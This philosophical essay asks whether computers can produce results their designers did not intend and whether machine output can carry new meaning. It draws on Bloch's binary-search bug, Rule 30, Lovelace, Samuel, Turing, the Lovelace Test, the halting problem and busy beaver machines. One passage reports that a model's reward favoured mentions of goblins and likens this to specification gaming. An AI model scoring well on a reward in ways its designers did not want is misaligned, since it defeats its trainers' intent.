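# Can a Computer Produce What Its Designers Did Not Intend, and Can Its Output Mean More Than They Expected?

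## What it is for a result to be unintended

A computer carries out only the instructions in its program. Yet programs often produce results that their writers did not want or did not expect, such as errors, odd shortcuts, intricate patterns and, lately, new theorems. People have argued since the 1840s over whether such results come from the designer or from the machine, and the spread of systems that learn from data has reopened the argument. There is a separate dispute about meaning, over whether a computer's output can be true, new or important in a way that no human had in mind. Words with several meanings, especially "unintended", confuse both disputes.

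Binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list, is a good example for distinguishing those things. The program looks at the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats with the rest, much as a person looks up a name in a phone book. Joshua Bloch, a software engineer, wrote the version that came with the programming language Java. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) prints all seventeen lines of it. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had earlier tested and published a version, with a proof that it was correct. Both programs contained the same mistake. Bloch's had been in use for about nine years when the mistake broke somebody's program.

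The mistake is in the line that finds the middle position by adding the lower and upper bounds and halving the sum. Java keeps these numbers in 32 bits, so the largest it can hold is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. Suppose the list has 1.5 billion entries and the target lies in the upper half. After one step the bounds are 750,000,000 and 1,499,999,999. Their sum, 2,249,999,999, is too big, so the machine stores −2,044,967,297, halves it, and looks for entry number −1,022,483,648. There is no such entry, so the program stops with an error. According to Bloch, lists that long were inconceivable when Bentley was writing in the 1980s, which largely explains why nobody noticed the fault for two decades.

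If "specification" covers everything the designer fixes before the run, the crash was specified, because those seventeen lines and that list could have produced nothing else. Engineers often use the word to mean a statement of what a program should do, and in that sense the crash violated the specification. Bloch did not intend the crash, since he wanted a search that works on every list. He also did not foresee it, which is a separate point because a designer can predict a result without wanting it. Afterwards, the crash can be explained with a few lines of arithmetic.

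Whether a programmer specified a result depends on what we count as part of the specification. According to *A survey of binary search*, programmers have argued at length over whether the bug belongs to the search method or to the integer type. It seems fairer to count the crash as something Bloch specified, because he chose to write in Java and its integer rules came with that choice. Someone who takes the method to be about ordinary whole numbers, which never wrap, could still say that he specified the right thing and Java failed to carry it out. C is a harder case, because a programmer can write every line and still not determine what the machine will do. Its 1999 standard leaves the result of an overflowing signed addition undefined, and a reader at Nokia pointed out to Bloch that his first proposed repair for C relied on such an addition.

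Other combinations are just as familiar:

| Kind of result | Specified | Intended | Foreseen | Explicable afterwards | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | Yes | No | No | Yes | An alarm app rings an hour late on the morning the clocks change |
| Welcome discovery | Yes | No | No | Yes | A route planner, steering round a closed road, turns up a quicker way to work |
| Known side effect | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Long video calls drain a phone's battery |
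| Result nobody can explain | Yes | The win, yes; the move, no | No | Not yet | A chess program wins with a quiet move that no annotator can account for |

A result can be unintended even when it is foreseen, though people use "unintended" and "unforeseen" interchangeably in everyday speech. A phone's makers know that running the phone drains its battery, but they don't intend the drain and would eliminate it if they could.

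The chess program's entry is split because people want things under a particular description. The programmers wanted a win but never had that move in mind. Bloch, likewise, wanted the position of whatever item a user might look up, without thinking of any particular user's list. A designer can therefore get exactly what he asked for and still find something in it that he had never thought of.

What counts as a welcome discovery also depends on how narrowly one describes the wish. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, published a mathematical result that came from asking Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers. Claude did not resolve it, and Anthropic calls the result the "unintended byproduct" of the request. That description is accurate if the wish was for a proof of the hypothesis, but less accurate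 if it was for any progress in that area.

### Explaining the steps and explaining the whole

Explaining each step of Bloch's crash also explains the result. That is not true of Rule 30, an even shorter program, which works on a row of cells, each black or white, and produces a new row from the old one. According to Wolfram Science, the website of Stephen Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*, if a cell and its right-hand neighbour were both white in the old row, the cell takes the colour its left-hand neighbour had; otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. Anyone can work out the rows by hand. With black written as 1 and white as 0, the first five rows from a single black cell are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001.

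Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, assumed that simple rules of this kind would give simple patterns. He recalls in *A New Kind of Science* that his first paper on the subject, in 1983, contained a picture of Rule 30, but it showed only 20 steps and he did not look at it carefully. Some years later he printed pictures of all 256 rules of the same type and saw that Rule 30 gave an irregular pattern that never settled down. At first, he writes on Wolfram Science, he did not believe the output could be correct. The result contradicted his expectation but did not frustrate any intention, because he ran the program to see what it would do, not to produce a particular pattern.

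Each cell in the tangle can be fully explained by applying the rule to the row above, but there is no such account of the whole. The column running down from the first black cell, for example, begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered money for a proof that this column never starts to repeat, and noted that it had not done so in the first billion steps. The question is still open. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proves that no column can end up all black or all white, whatever finite set of black cells one starts from, but leaves open every longer cycle, including a simple alternation of black and white. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a simple machine that computed the column by reading the binary digits of the step number, lowest digit first, would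 need at least 8,191 internal states. This rules out small shortcuts of one kind but does not answer the prize questions.

Rule 90, a close relative of Rule 30, shows what an account of the whole would look like. Under Rule 90, a cell turns white whenever its two neighbours match. Condrey starts it with two black cells on either side of a white one, and the middle cell stays white for ever. We can know this without running the rule, because the pattern is its own mirror image and so the middle cell's neighbours always match. When Rule 30 starts from the same row, the middle cell does not stay white.

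Similarly, a proof can be checked at every step without anyone understanding it as a whole. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day. The result was fully intended, yet Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who took part in the checking, remarked in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Alpöge held back Claude's account in ordinary language because of its length, which he gave as 60,000 pages, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

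The proof became easier to understand almost at once. By 25 November a group at Anthropic had cut it to 76,000 lines, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then set out the core argument in 15 steps. Other people published expositions of more than a thousand pages each, written largely with AI, which no independent human reviewer had yet read in full. The claim that nobody can explain a result can therefore stop being true over time, and it can remain true of the details after someone has explained the main idea.

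### Programs that follow instructions and systems that learn

Bloch's search and Rule 30 are both deterministic programs, which means that from the same starting point and the same input, they go through the same steps to the same output. Many programs that seem to choose at random are also deterministic. They take their "random" numbers from a calculation that begins with a number called the seed, and the same seed gives the same choices. Determinism does not make a program predictable in practice. Rule 30 will produce the same millionth row on every computer, but someone still has to work out what that row is.

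A learning system gets its behaviour from training on data or reward, whereas an ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote line by line. Programmers write the training procedure, which gradually adjusts a large set of numbers that govern how the system responds. To build a spam filter this way, a programmer supplies thousands of labelled messages, and training finds numbers that sort them well, so nobody has to write down which words are suspicious. Once training stops and the numbers no longer change, the filter may well be deterministic. It can be just as repeatable as Bloch's search, even though it got its behaviour from training.

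The objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down, such as the share of messages that the filter sorts correctly. When it consists of points for good behaviour, people usually call it a reward. The designer chooses the objective, so it belongs to the specification, along with the program and the training data. But it is only a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and things that nobody had thought about can score well on it.

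OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had a harmless case of this. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their answers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that uses of "goblin" rose by 175 percent after that model's launch. The company eventually traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" style of answering. A reward for good answers in that style also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that this happened in 76.2 percent of the datasets the company audited. The Nerdy style accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, and further training spread the habit to other styles.

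No instruction mentioned goblins, and nobody wanted or predicted them, but the reward favoured them. In that sense they were in the specification, though no one could have found them by reading it. The episode resembles specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way its designers did not want, but it is milder. It also shows that an explanation may help little after the fact. In *Where the goblins came from*, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and that the new model had the habit too.

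### Three things "meaning" can be

"Meaning" needs the same treatment as "unintended". Suppose an engineer sees Bloch's program stop with an error about entry number −1,022,483,648. She can infer that the list has more than a billion entries, because the faulty line causes this error only on very long lists. The crash means that the list is long in the same way that smoke means fire, although Bloch did not design it as a signal. Philosophers call this natural meaning, in which one thing is reliable evidence of another and no speaker has to be involved.

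Now suppose the program runs properly on a list of ten names, doesn't find the name it is looking for, and returns −4. Under the convention Bloch built in, a negative number means that the name is absent and also indicates where it would belong, in this case just after the third name. An output like this has meaning in the way a sentence does, so it can be false, as it would be if a faulty program returned −4 when the name was in the list. Natural meaning can't be false in this way, because if there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire, even if people thought it did.

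The third sense is significance, the difference that something makes to a person who reads it. Bloch took his bug as a humbling lesson in how hard it is to write even a small piece of code correctly. The error message did not contain that lesson, and it was hardly evidence for anything so general. Another programmer could read the same message, change one line and think no more about it.

### Two questions and the main answers to them

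One question is whether a computer can produce a result that its designers did not intend. If it can, we can also ask whether the designers or the machine originated the result, meaning they were its source in a sense that earns credit. Surprising somebody is not enough for origination, because surprise depends on what the observer expected as well as on what the machine did. For example, Rule 30 astonished Wolfram, but it would not astonish someone who had read his book.

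The other question is whether a machine's output can express something true, new or significant that no human had in mind. An unintended output need not do so. No one could have guessed with confidence the colour of the millionth cell in Rule 30's middle column, yet a black cell there expresses nothing, and hardly anyone has reason to care about it. An output can also express something true and new without being a surprise. A pocket calculator that multiplies 7,919 by 6,841 does exactly what its makers intended when it shows 54,173,879, which is correct and which quite possibly nobody had ever thought of before.

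The oldest view of where a computer's results come from is that a machine gives back only what people have put into it. This view goes back to Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark about Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine. A rival view holds that the consequences of a specification go beyond what its author foresees. It descends from Turing's (1950) reply, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, that machines often took him by surprise. A more recent view holds that learning is the deciding factor, because training on data takes the result out of the designer's control. Philosophers also disagree about what gives words meaning. Some hold that a speaker must mean something by them, while others think the shared conventions of a language are enough, whoever or whatever produced the words.

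## The view that a machine gives back only what was put into it

Lovelace's remark comes from her notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards. Babbage lectured on the engine in Turin in August 1840, and Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Lovelace translated it the next year and, working closely with Babbage, added the notes. Nobody ever built a full-scale engine, so the notes remain the most comprehensive description of its more advanced powers, according to *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes*.

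Lovelace makes the remark near the beginning of Note G, the last of her *Notes by the Translator*, where she sets out to correct "exaggerated ideas" about the engine. She writes that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She says it can follow analysis, by which she means the mathematics of general formulas, but cannot anticipate any new truth there. Its role is to make available what people already know. She also warns against underrating the engine, as people tend to do with something new after finding that they have overrated it.

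Lovelace's own example in the same note shows that the engine could return answers nobody already had, although the passage, read alone, seems to deny this. The Bernoulli numbers are a sequence of fractions, useful in many parts of mathematics, and each can be calculated from the ones before it. Lovelace worked out that 25 cards, each ordering one arithmetical operation, would be enough to calculate all of them in succession, because the engine could repeat the same cards indefinitely. Whoever prepared the cards had to know the steps but did not have to know any of the numbers.

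To "know how to order" a result, then, is to know a procedure for getting it. Lovelace says in Note F that the engine could work out formulas nobody had worked out before, and she thought the value of this might be "almost incalculable". She also expected the engine to correct people's mistakes. Astronomers had published about 295 coefficients describing irregularities in the Moon's motion, and their calculations disagreed even about the plus or minus sign in fourteen cases. Of the rest, only 101 matched exactly. She believed that most such discrepancies came from errors in working out the coefficients, and that the engine would eliminate these errors.

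She went further in two places. She suggested that people might invent mathematical laws arbitrarily, set the engine to work on them, and get results they would not otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she doubted that this would ever be more than "a kind of philosophical amusement". Wolfram did much the same when he printed pictures of all 256 of his simple rules. Lovelace also suggested that the engine might compose elaborate music of any length if somebody could express the relations between musical notes as operations.

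Lovelace never defines "originate", but these passages narrow its meaning considerably. If people supplied the rules, the engine does not originate a number that nobody has calculated before or, apparently, a piece of music that nobody has heard. To originate something, it would have to arrive at a relation or a method that nobody had given it the means to reach. She is also writing about one particular machine. *Reading Note G*, in *Digital Humanities Quarterly*, finds in her notes a picture of human and machine as co-authors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that she meant to give the machine no part in the work.

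The physicist Douglas Hartree revived Lovelace's remark in his 1949 book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, which Turing quoted the following year. Hartree thought the remark did not rule out building electronic equipment that could learn or "think for itself." He considered it an open and exciting question whether this was possible in principle. He claimed only that the machines built or planned at the time did not seem to have this ability, and Turing agreed.

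Neither Lovelace nor Hartree held the crude version of the view, that a computer can only tell us what we already know. In the strongest version, the output may be unknown, unexpected and better than anything the designers could have managed, but people supplied everything that determined it: the steps, the data and the aim. On this account the machine adds only speed and accuracy, so someone astonished by the result has learned something about what people put in.

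### Samuel on intentions

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, extended this argument from results to purposes, even though he had written a program that got better at draughts with practice. He was replying to *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), which warned that machines that learn may develop unforeseen strategies faster than their programmers can follow. *Science* published his reply in September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its main claims.

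Samuel starts from the premise that a machine is not a genie. It does not work by magic and has no will, so "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except in the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it appears to have, he argues, are the programmer's, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules that the programmer also specified. The machine cannot act on any of these intentions until somebody has told it how. He concludes that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

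This argument depends mostly on the word "derived", which causes no trouble when the derivation is short. One step in Lovelace's program for the Bernoulli numbers is a subtraction that shows whether the engine has finished the first number. If the result is zero, the engine stores that number and can begin the next. If it is greater than zero, the engine continues working on the first. A spectator might say that the engine was trying to finish one number before starting another. Samuel would say that this was Lovelace's aim, and he would be right, since she chose the test and knew both possible outcomes.

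A chess program is a harder case. Suppose its programmer gave it only the rules, the aim of winning and a method for comparing positions. During one game it spends eight moves shutting in its opponent's bishop. The programmer never thought about that bishop and may not play well enough to see why shutting it in helps. Still, if someone explained the plan to her, she would presumably accept it as a way to win. It seems reasonable enough to call the plan a subsidiary intention of hers, although she never had it in mind.

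ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins does not fit this pattern. The habit was derived from OpenAI's own reward in the sense Samuel describes, but OpenAI would not have accepted goblins as a means to anything. People do not intend every consequence of what they do. If they intended whatever followed from their rules, OpenAI would have intended the goblins and Bloch would have intended his crash. A consequence that takes a billion steps to arrive is, if anything, less likely to be intended than one that takes two.

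Samuel could drop the claim that the subsidiary intentions belong to the programmer and say only that they come from nowhere else. The length of the computation is then no objection, because the billionth step of a derivation adds nothing that was missing at the first. I think this weaker claim is true of deterministic programs, but it doesn't show that the programmer deserves credit for the result, as the view was supposed to. Every theorem in Euclid's geometry follows from his axioms, yet we credit a new theorem to the person who proves it, not to Euclid. So the fact that a result follows from what the programmer laid down isn't enough to make her its source.

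The argument works better for blame than for credit, and Samuel seems to have cared most about blame. In March 1981 he drafted comments on a 1952 essay by Wiener, and picked out a sentence that located the danger of machines in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will (Samuel, 1981). Samuel wrote that this conclusion was still valid, although computers had become far more complex, and that people who shared Wiener's later fears were attacking the computer for human failings. One can agree with much of this without accepting that programmers intend whatever their programs do. A company can be responsible for a result it neither wanted nor foresaw, such as the failure of a badly designed brake.

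### A test for origination

Lovelace's remark gives no way of telling whether a machine has originated something. In 2001, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed one in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. They were dissatisfied with the Turing Test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it take it for a person. They thought it had encouraged programmers to build tricks that the programmers knew only fooled people. Their own test therefore requires the machine to defeat its designer.

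Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, restates their test as three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- The system produces some output.
- The output results from processes that the system can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
- The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the system produced the output.

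Any working program meets the first condition. The second excludes the same malfunctions that Samuel did, but allows programs that use pseudo-random numbers, since a fixed seed makes them repeatable. The third is the hardest to meet. Surprising the designer is not enough, because the designer may later find the explanation. The clause about "someone with the designer's knowledge" also means that a machine cannot pass merely because its designer is forgetful or lazy.

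According to Riedl, critics of the test complain that nothing could pass it, because anyone with the resources to build a system also has the resources to explain its output, given enough time. Learning systems fail too, they argue, because one can work out what data would have led to the output. For example, if a spam filter throws out a message about an unpaid invoice, its designer can infer that many of the messages labelled as spam in its training data mentioned invoices.

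The view that a machine gives back only what was put into it sounds plausible for a small filter, but much less so for a large neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training. Suppose a language model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and its designer explains that it was trained on text from the internet. She could have given the same explanation if it had correctly given Canberra. Her explanation accounts for the model's ability to answer such questions, but not for how it produced this answer.

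She could do better by going through the computation. With the trained numbers, the question and the seed fixed, she can run the model again and write down every multiplication and addition that leads to "Sydney". That record is complete, though nobody could learn much from reading it. If it counts as an explanation, no deterministic program can pass the test, however remarkable its output.

A more natural standard lies between these two. The designer can explain the answer if she can describe what in the computation led to it, in terms that a person can follow and that would let her predict when the model would answer differently. Large networks often pass the test by this standard, but too easily. OpenAI's account of the goblins explains why the habit arose, but not why a goblin turned up in one answer and not in the next. If that gap is enough to pass, every such goblin counts as something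 the model originated. A model could also go from passing to failing because researchers had found better ways of studying it, even though neither the model nor what it had written had changed.

The test therefore has a problem on any reading of "explain". No program can pass on a loose or very literal reading, and on the sensible reading an inexplicable blunder passes as easily as an inexplicably brilliant result. Being unable to explain a result may be a sign that the designer did not put it there in any straightforward way, but the same difficulty would arise with any process too large to follow.

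Riedl's replacement, the Lovelace 2.0 Test, drops the question of explanation. A human evaluator picks a type of work, such as a story or a painting, and sets requirements for it. A referee can veto requirements that would be unrealistic for an average person. The system passes if it produces a work that satisfies the evaluator. Riedl gives the example of a love story about a boy and a girl, in which aliens have to carry off the boy and a cat that can talk has to help the girl rescue the world. The story only has to meet the requirements and doesn't have to be better than what an average person without training could write.

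The evaluator can also keep adding requirements, one at a time, until the system fails. Averaging the results over many evaluators gives a score for comparing systems. (Riedl calls this score the mean number of challenges passed, but his formula averages the number of the first challenge failed, which is one higher.) No score qualifies a system as intelligent, which Riedl acknowledges is a drawback of the design.

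The new test also has little to do with Lovelace's claim, which is a bigger problem for the present question. In 2014 no story generator could pass it, whereas any current chatbot will write the story about the cat on request. That is real progress in following instructions, but Lovelace said the engine could follow instructions. A system might satisfy every evaluator with stories whose every element came from its designers.

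### Surprise without originality

Both the original Lovelace Test and Turing's reply to Lovelace, that machines often took him by surprise, judge origination by what somebody failed to explain or expect. The philosopher Sylvie Delacroix argued in 2021 that this changes the subject. Lovelace never mentioned surprise, and surprising someone is neither necessary nor sufficient for originating something. A rainbow can surprise us although it has originated nothing, and a gifted mathematician can prove an original theorem without surprising anyone who knows her.

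Delacroix also separates trivial surprises from non-trivial ones. A trivial surprise is a failed prediction, such as Turing had when a machine showed that he had done a sum too hastily. We are constantly surprised in this way because our memory and ability to calculate are limited. A non-trivial surprise makes us reconsider how we understand ourselves or the world. A program that predicts crystal structures produces a trivial surprise if it merely fills a gap in a table, but a non-trivial one if a structure it predicts makes scientists revise what they believed about crystals.

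A non-trivial surprise, such as the rainbow, may have no originator. Delacroix therefore also distinguishes surprises that arise partly from somebody's attempt to be original from those that depend only on how the observer interprets what happened. She says an attempt at originality involves understanding the expectations other people share and challenging them in a way those people can still understand. A toddler's improvised dance may be unlike any other, but the toddler has not originated anything if nothing comes of it.

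Delacroix applies this to AlphaGo, the program whose surprising 37th move in a 2016 game of Go led experts to rethink their strategy. The move was one of many that the rules allowed, and the program found it without interpreting anyone's expectations. She calls the move "generative" but denies that it was original. She thinks that if anyone originated something, it was the experts, who could have dismissed the move as an oddity but saw that it gave them reason to question their assumptions.

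The distinction between surprise and originality is sound, and it defeats any argument that a machine originated something merely because nobody expected it. Delacroix's verdict on AlphaGo is more doubtful. If a human professional had found the same move while thinking only about how to win, with no interest in what other players would make of it, most people would credit the player, not the commentators who later worked out why the move was good. Delacroix could answer that a professional has absorbed the conventions of Go and cannot help playing for or against them. Even so, the example suggests that trying to challenge expectations is only one of several routes to originality.

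Her conclusion also depends on what machines can do, and she was writing about the systems of 2021. She thought they fell far short of the interpretive ability that originality requires. Language models can now describe the conventions of a sonnet and suggest ways of breaking them. People dispute whether the models are interpreting those conventions or only reproducing other people's interpretations, and Lovelace's remark about cards and operations cannot settle that dispute.

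### Would people meet the standard?

The view holds that a machine originates nothing because everything that determined its output came from outside it. The main reply is that the same reasoning would seem to rule out originality in people, who don't choose their genes, first language or early teachers. Turing made this point in 1950, when he asked who could be certain that his own original work did not simply grow out of what he had been taught or come from following well-known general principles.

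Samuel anticipated the difficulty, so his argument ends with a choice between magic and denying that humans have a will. He evidently expected readers to reject both. But many philosophers think that human actions have causes like everything else and that people still have a will, because having one means acting on one's own reasons. If they are right, Samuel's choice leaves out the most plausible option. If real originality instead requires a will without prior causes, Samuel needs evidence that people have one, and the fact that machines lack one is not evidence that people do.

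The Lovelace Test has the same problem. A person has no designer, so it is unclear whose failure to explain would count. Suppose a future neuroscientist took the designer's place and could fully explain how a poet came to write a certain line. It would be odd to conclude that the poet had not originated the line, or that poets had been original only while neuroscientists could not explain their work.

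Delacroix's account holds up against this reply better than Samuel's. She accepts that history and upbringing shape everyone's outlook, and she thinks people achieve originality from within that inheritance, through what they do with it. This standard leaves room for human originality, but it no longer supports a general rule about machines. Finding out whether a given system can do the same with its own inheritance requires examining that system.

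A defender of the older view can still argue that programming differs from upbringing, because a programmer specifies what the machine will do, while parents and teachers only influence a child. That is a good reason to treat Lovelace's 25 cards differently from a child's schooling. It is a weaker reason to treat a language model differently, because its training data is largely text that other people wrote for their own purposes, and its designers have never read most of it. Everything in that text may have come from human beings, as the view requires. But if the model produces a good line of verse, its designers have no better claim to the line for having supplied the text than a librarian has to the poems of someone who grew up reading in the library.

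## The view that consequences outrun the designer's foresight

Turing argued that even if a working computer does only what people order it to do, they may not know what they are ordering. In his 1950 paper, he considered a version of Lovelace's remark that says a machine can never "take us by surprise", and answered that machines frequently surprised him. This happened because he would assume that the voltage at one point in a circuit was the same as at another, forget that he had assumed it, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment.

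This example is weak on its own, because a more careful man would have checked the voltage. Turing makes a better argument a few lines later. He suggests that people who think machines can't surprise anyone assume that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it takes in the fact. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this assumption, which is often useful but false. People who make it also see "no virtue in the mere working out of consequences", because they assume there is nothing left to work out.

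In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk on the BBC's Third Programme, Turing (1951) discussed Lovelace's remark that the engine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. He granted that this described how people used computers at the time, when a mathematician planned the whole procedure in advance and liked it better the less doubt there was about what would happen. But he rejected the claim, which readers are tempted to add, that the machine can do nothing else. Someone who plants a seed gets a plant without understanding germination, and a programmer can give orders without understanding what will result. If the result was interesting and the programmer had not anticipated it, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated something, rather than that the behaviour was implicit in the program and the originality entirely the programmer's.

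Whether a result was anticipated depends on the programmer, and whether it is interesting depends on the audience. Neither condition concerns how the machine works, so Delacroix's objection that surprise is not originality applies here too. The comparison with the seed has a similar weakness. It gives good reason to deny the gardener credit for designing the plant, but hardly any reason to credit the seed instead.

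Turing's claim about consequences is stronger than his claim about origination if it covers more than a designer's careless mistakes. He mentions a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defies anyone to predict its answers from earlier ones. But someone who sees only the answers knows much less about the program than the designer, who can read it. The question is whether a careful designer with the whole specification could still fail to see what follows from it.

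### Questions that no general method can answer

Suppose she wants to know whether a program will ever stop. If she runs it and it stops, she has her answer. If it is still going after a week, it may stop tomorrow or never. She would like a method that reads any program and gives the right answer every time, but a line of work that Turing began in 1936 shows that there isn't one. The usual proof starts by supposing that there is:

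1. Suppose a program called Checker takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always answers correctly whether that program would stop on that input.
2. Use Checker to write a second program, Contrary. Given the text of a program, Contrary asks Checker whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
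3. Now give Contrary its own text. If Checker answers that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops for ever. If Checker answers that it will loop for ever, it stops.
4. Checker is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

Whatever fixed procedure the designer adopts, it will give the wrong answer or no answer for some program. More care or a faster computer would not change this.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended this result to almost everything a designer might want to know about a program. Rice's theorem is that no general method can tell which programs have a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others don't. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, describe the theorem as a generalisation of the halting result. For example, suppose a tool could tell whether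 any given program will ever print the word "goblin". We could take any program, remove its ability to print, and add a line at the end that prints "goblin". The altered program would print the word exactly when the original would have stopped, so the tool would also solve the halting problem.

Both theorems are about methods that must work on every program. They don't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program, and sensible programmers write programs they can reason about. Binary search, for instance, must stop because each pass leaves a shorter stretch of the list to search.

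The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so without further input it must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, one could wait to see which happens. But Turing estimated that the Manchester computer, which had far less memory than a modern watch, had about 1 followed by 50,000 zeros possible states.

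### The busy beaver

The busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, best shows that small, simple programs can cause this trouble too, not just huge or perverse ones such as Contrary. It concerns Turing machines, imaginary computers that work on an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. A machine reads one cell at a time and is always in one of a few states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that a machine with n states can take before stopping, if it starts on a tape of 0s.

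With five states and two symbols, the table has ten entries. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, give the table of the winning machine:

| State | If the cell contains 0 | If the cell contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, go to B | Write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | Write 1, move right, go to C | Write 1, move right, go to B |
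| C | Write 1, move right, go to D | Write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | Write 1, move left, go to A | Write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | Stop | Write 0, move left, go to A |

Starting in state A, the machine writes four 1s in its first four steps. After seven steps it has turned back and erased two of them, and after fifteen it has a row of six. It would have halted at the seventh step, when it was in state E, if the cell had contained 0. Anyone can continue with a pencil, but it is hard to see from the table that the machine will run for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

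Experts did not foresee this. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof in 1983 that S(4) is 107. That same year, a two-day competition in Dortmund produced a five-state machine that ran for 134,467 steps. The machine in the table, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1989, ran about 350 times as long. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove it to be the winner. In the spring of 2024, a contributor known as mxdys in an online collaboration released a proof, verified by the proof-checking program Coq, that it was.

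Marxen and Buntrock could find their machine's step count by running it. It took 35 years to show that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping, because this required determining whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. The collaborators wrote programs that settled all but 13 of these cases, then proved separately that each of the 13 machines never stops. One of them falls into a repeating loop, but only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so no one could have discovered this by watching it run.

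There can't be a general formula for S(n) either. If there were, one could solve the halting problem by running any n-state machine for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that would never stop.

Bigger tables can encode famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, meaning that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. A 744-state machine does the same for the Riemann hypothesis. The people who built that machine knew every entry in its table but could not tell whether it would ever stop. A 748-state machine stops only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict one another. By a theorem of Gödel's, those axioms can't prove that it runs for ever unless they are contradictory.

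The open problems start at six states. One six-state machine, called Antihydra, in effect performs a calculation that starts with the number 8. At each step it multiplies the current number by 3, subtracts 1 if the result is odd, and then halves it. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. The machine stops if there have ever been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If the sequence behaves like a series of coin tosses, the chance of this, written as a decimal, has over 224 million zeros after the point before any other digit, but nobody has proved that the machine never stops.

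Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge have recently made partial progress on machines of this size. Their system, built on Google's language model Gemini, found and formally proved new rules for 11 six-state machines, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026). Each rule covers many of a machine's steps at once, but even with these rules, no one yet knows whether any of the 11 ever stops.

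### Rule 90, Rule 30 and shortcuts

Rule 90 has a shortcut for working out which cells are black when it starts from a single black cell. Only every other cell in row t can be black. If those cells are numbered from 0 at the left to t at the right, cell k is black exactly when t, written in binary, has a 1 in every place where k has one. Row 5, for example, is 101 in binary. Cells 0, 1, 4 and 5 (000, 001, 100 and 101) are therefore black, while cells 2 and 3 (010 and 011) are white because they have a 1 in the middle place, where 5 has a 0.

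The test comes from a nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas about which entries in Pascal's triangle are odd. Since 1,000,000 has seven 1s in binary, the millionth row has exactly 2⁷, or 128, black cells in a width of about two million. Finding this by applying the rule would require filling in about a trillion cells.

The formulas for the two rules, as Condrey writes them, differ only slightly. In both, a cell turns black if its left neighbour's colour differs from a second value. In Rule 90 that value is the right neighbour's colour, while in Rule 30 it is black when either the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. With Rule 90, one can work out the pattern from each starting cell separately and lay the patterns over one another, with two blacks cancelling to white. This doesn't work for Rule 30, because once one of the two cells in the "or" is black, the colour of the other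 has no effect.

Nobody knows a similar test for an arbitrary cell of Rule 30, and nobody has proved that none exists. Another of Wolfram's prize questions is whether finding the nth cell of the middle column always takes work at least proportional to n.

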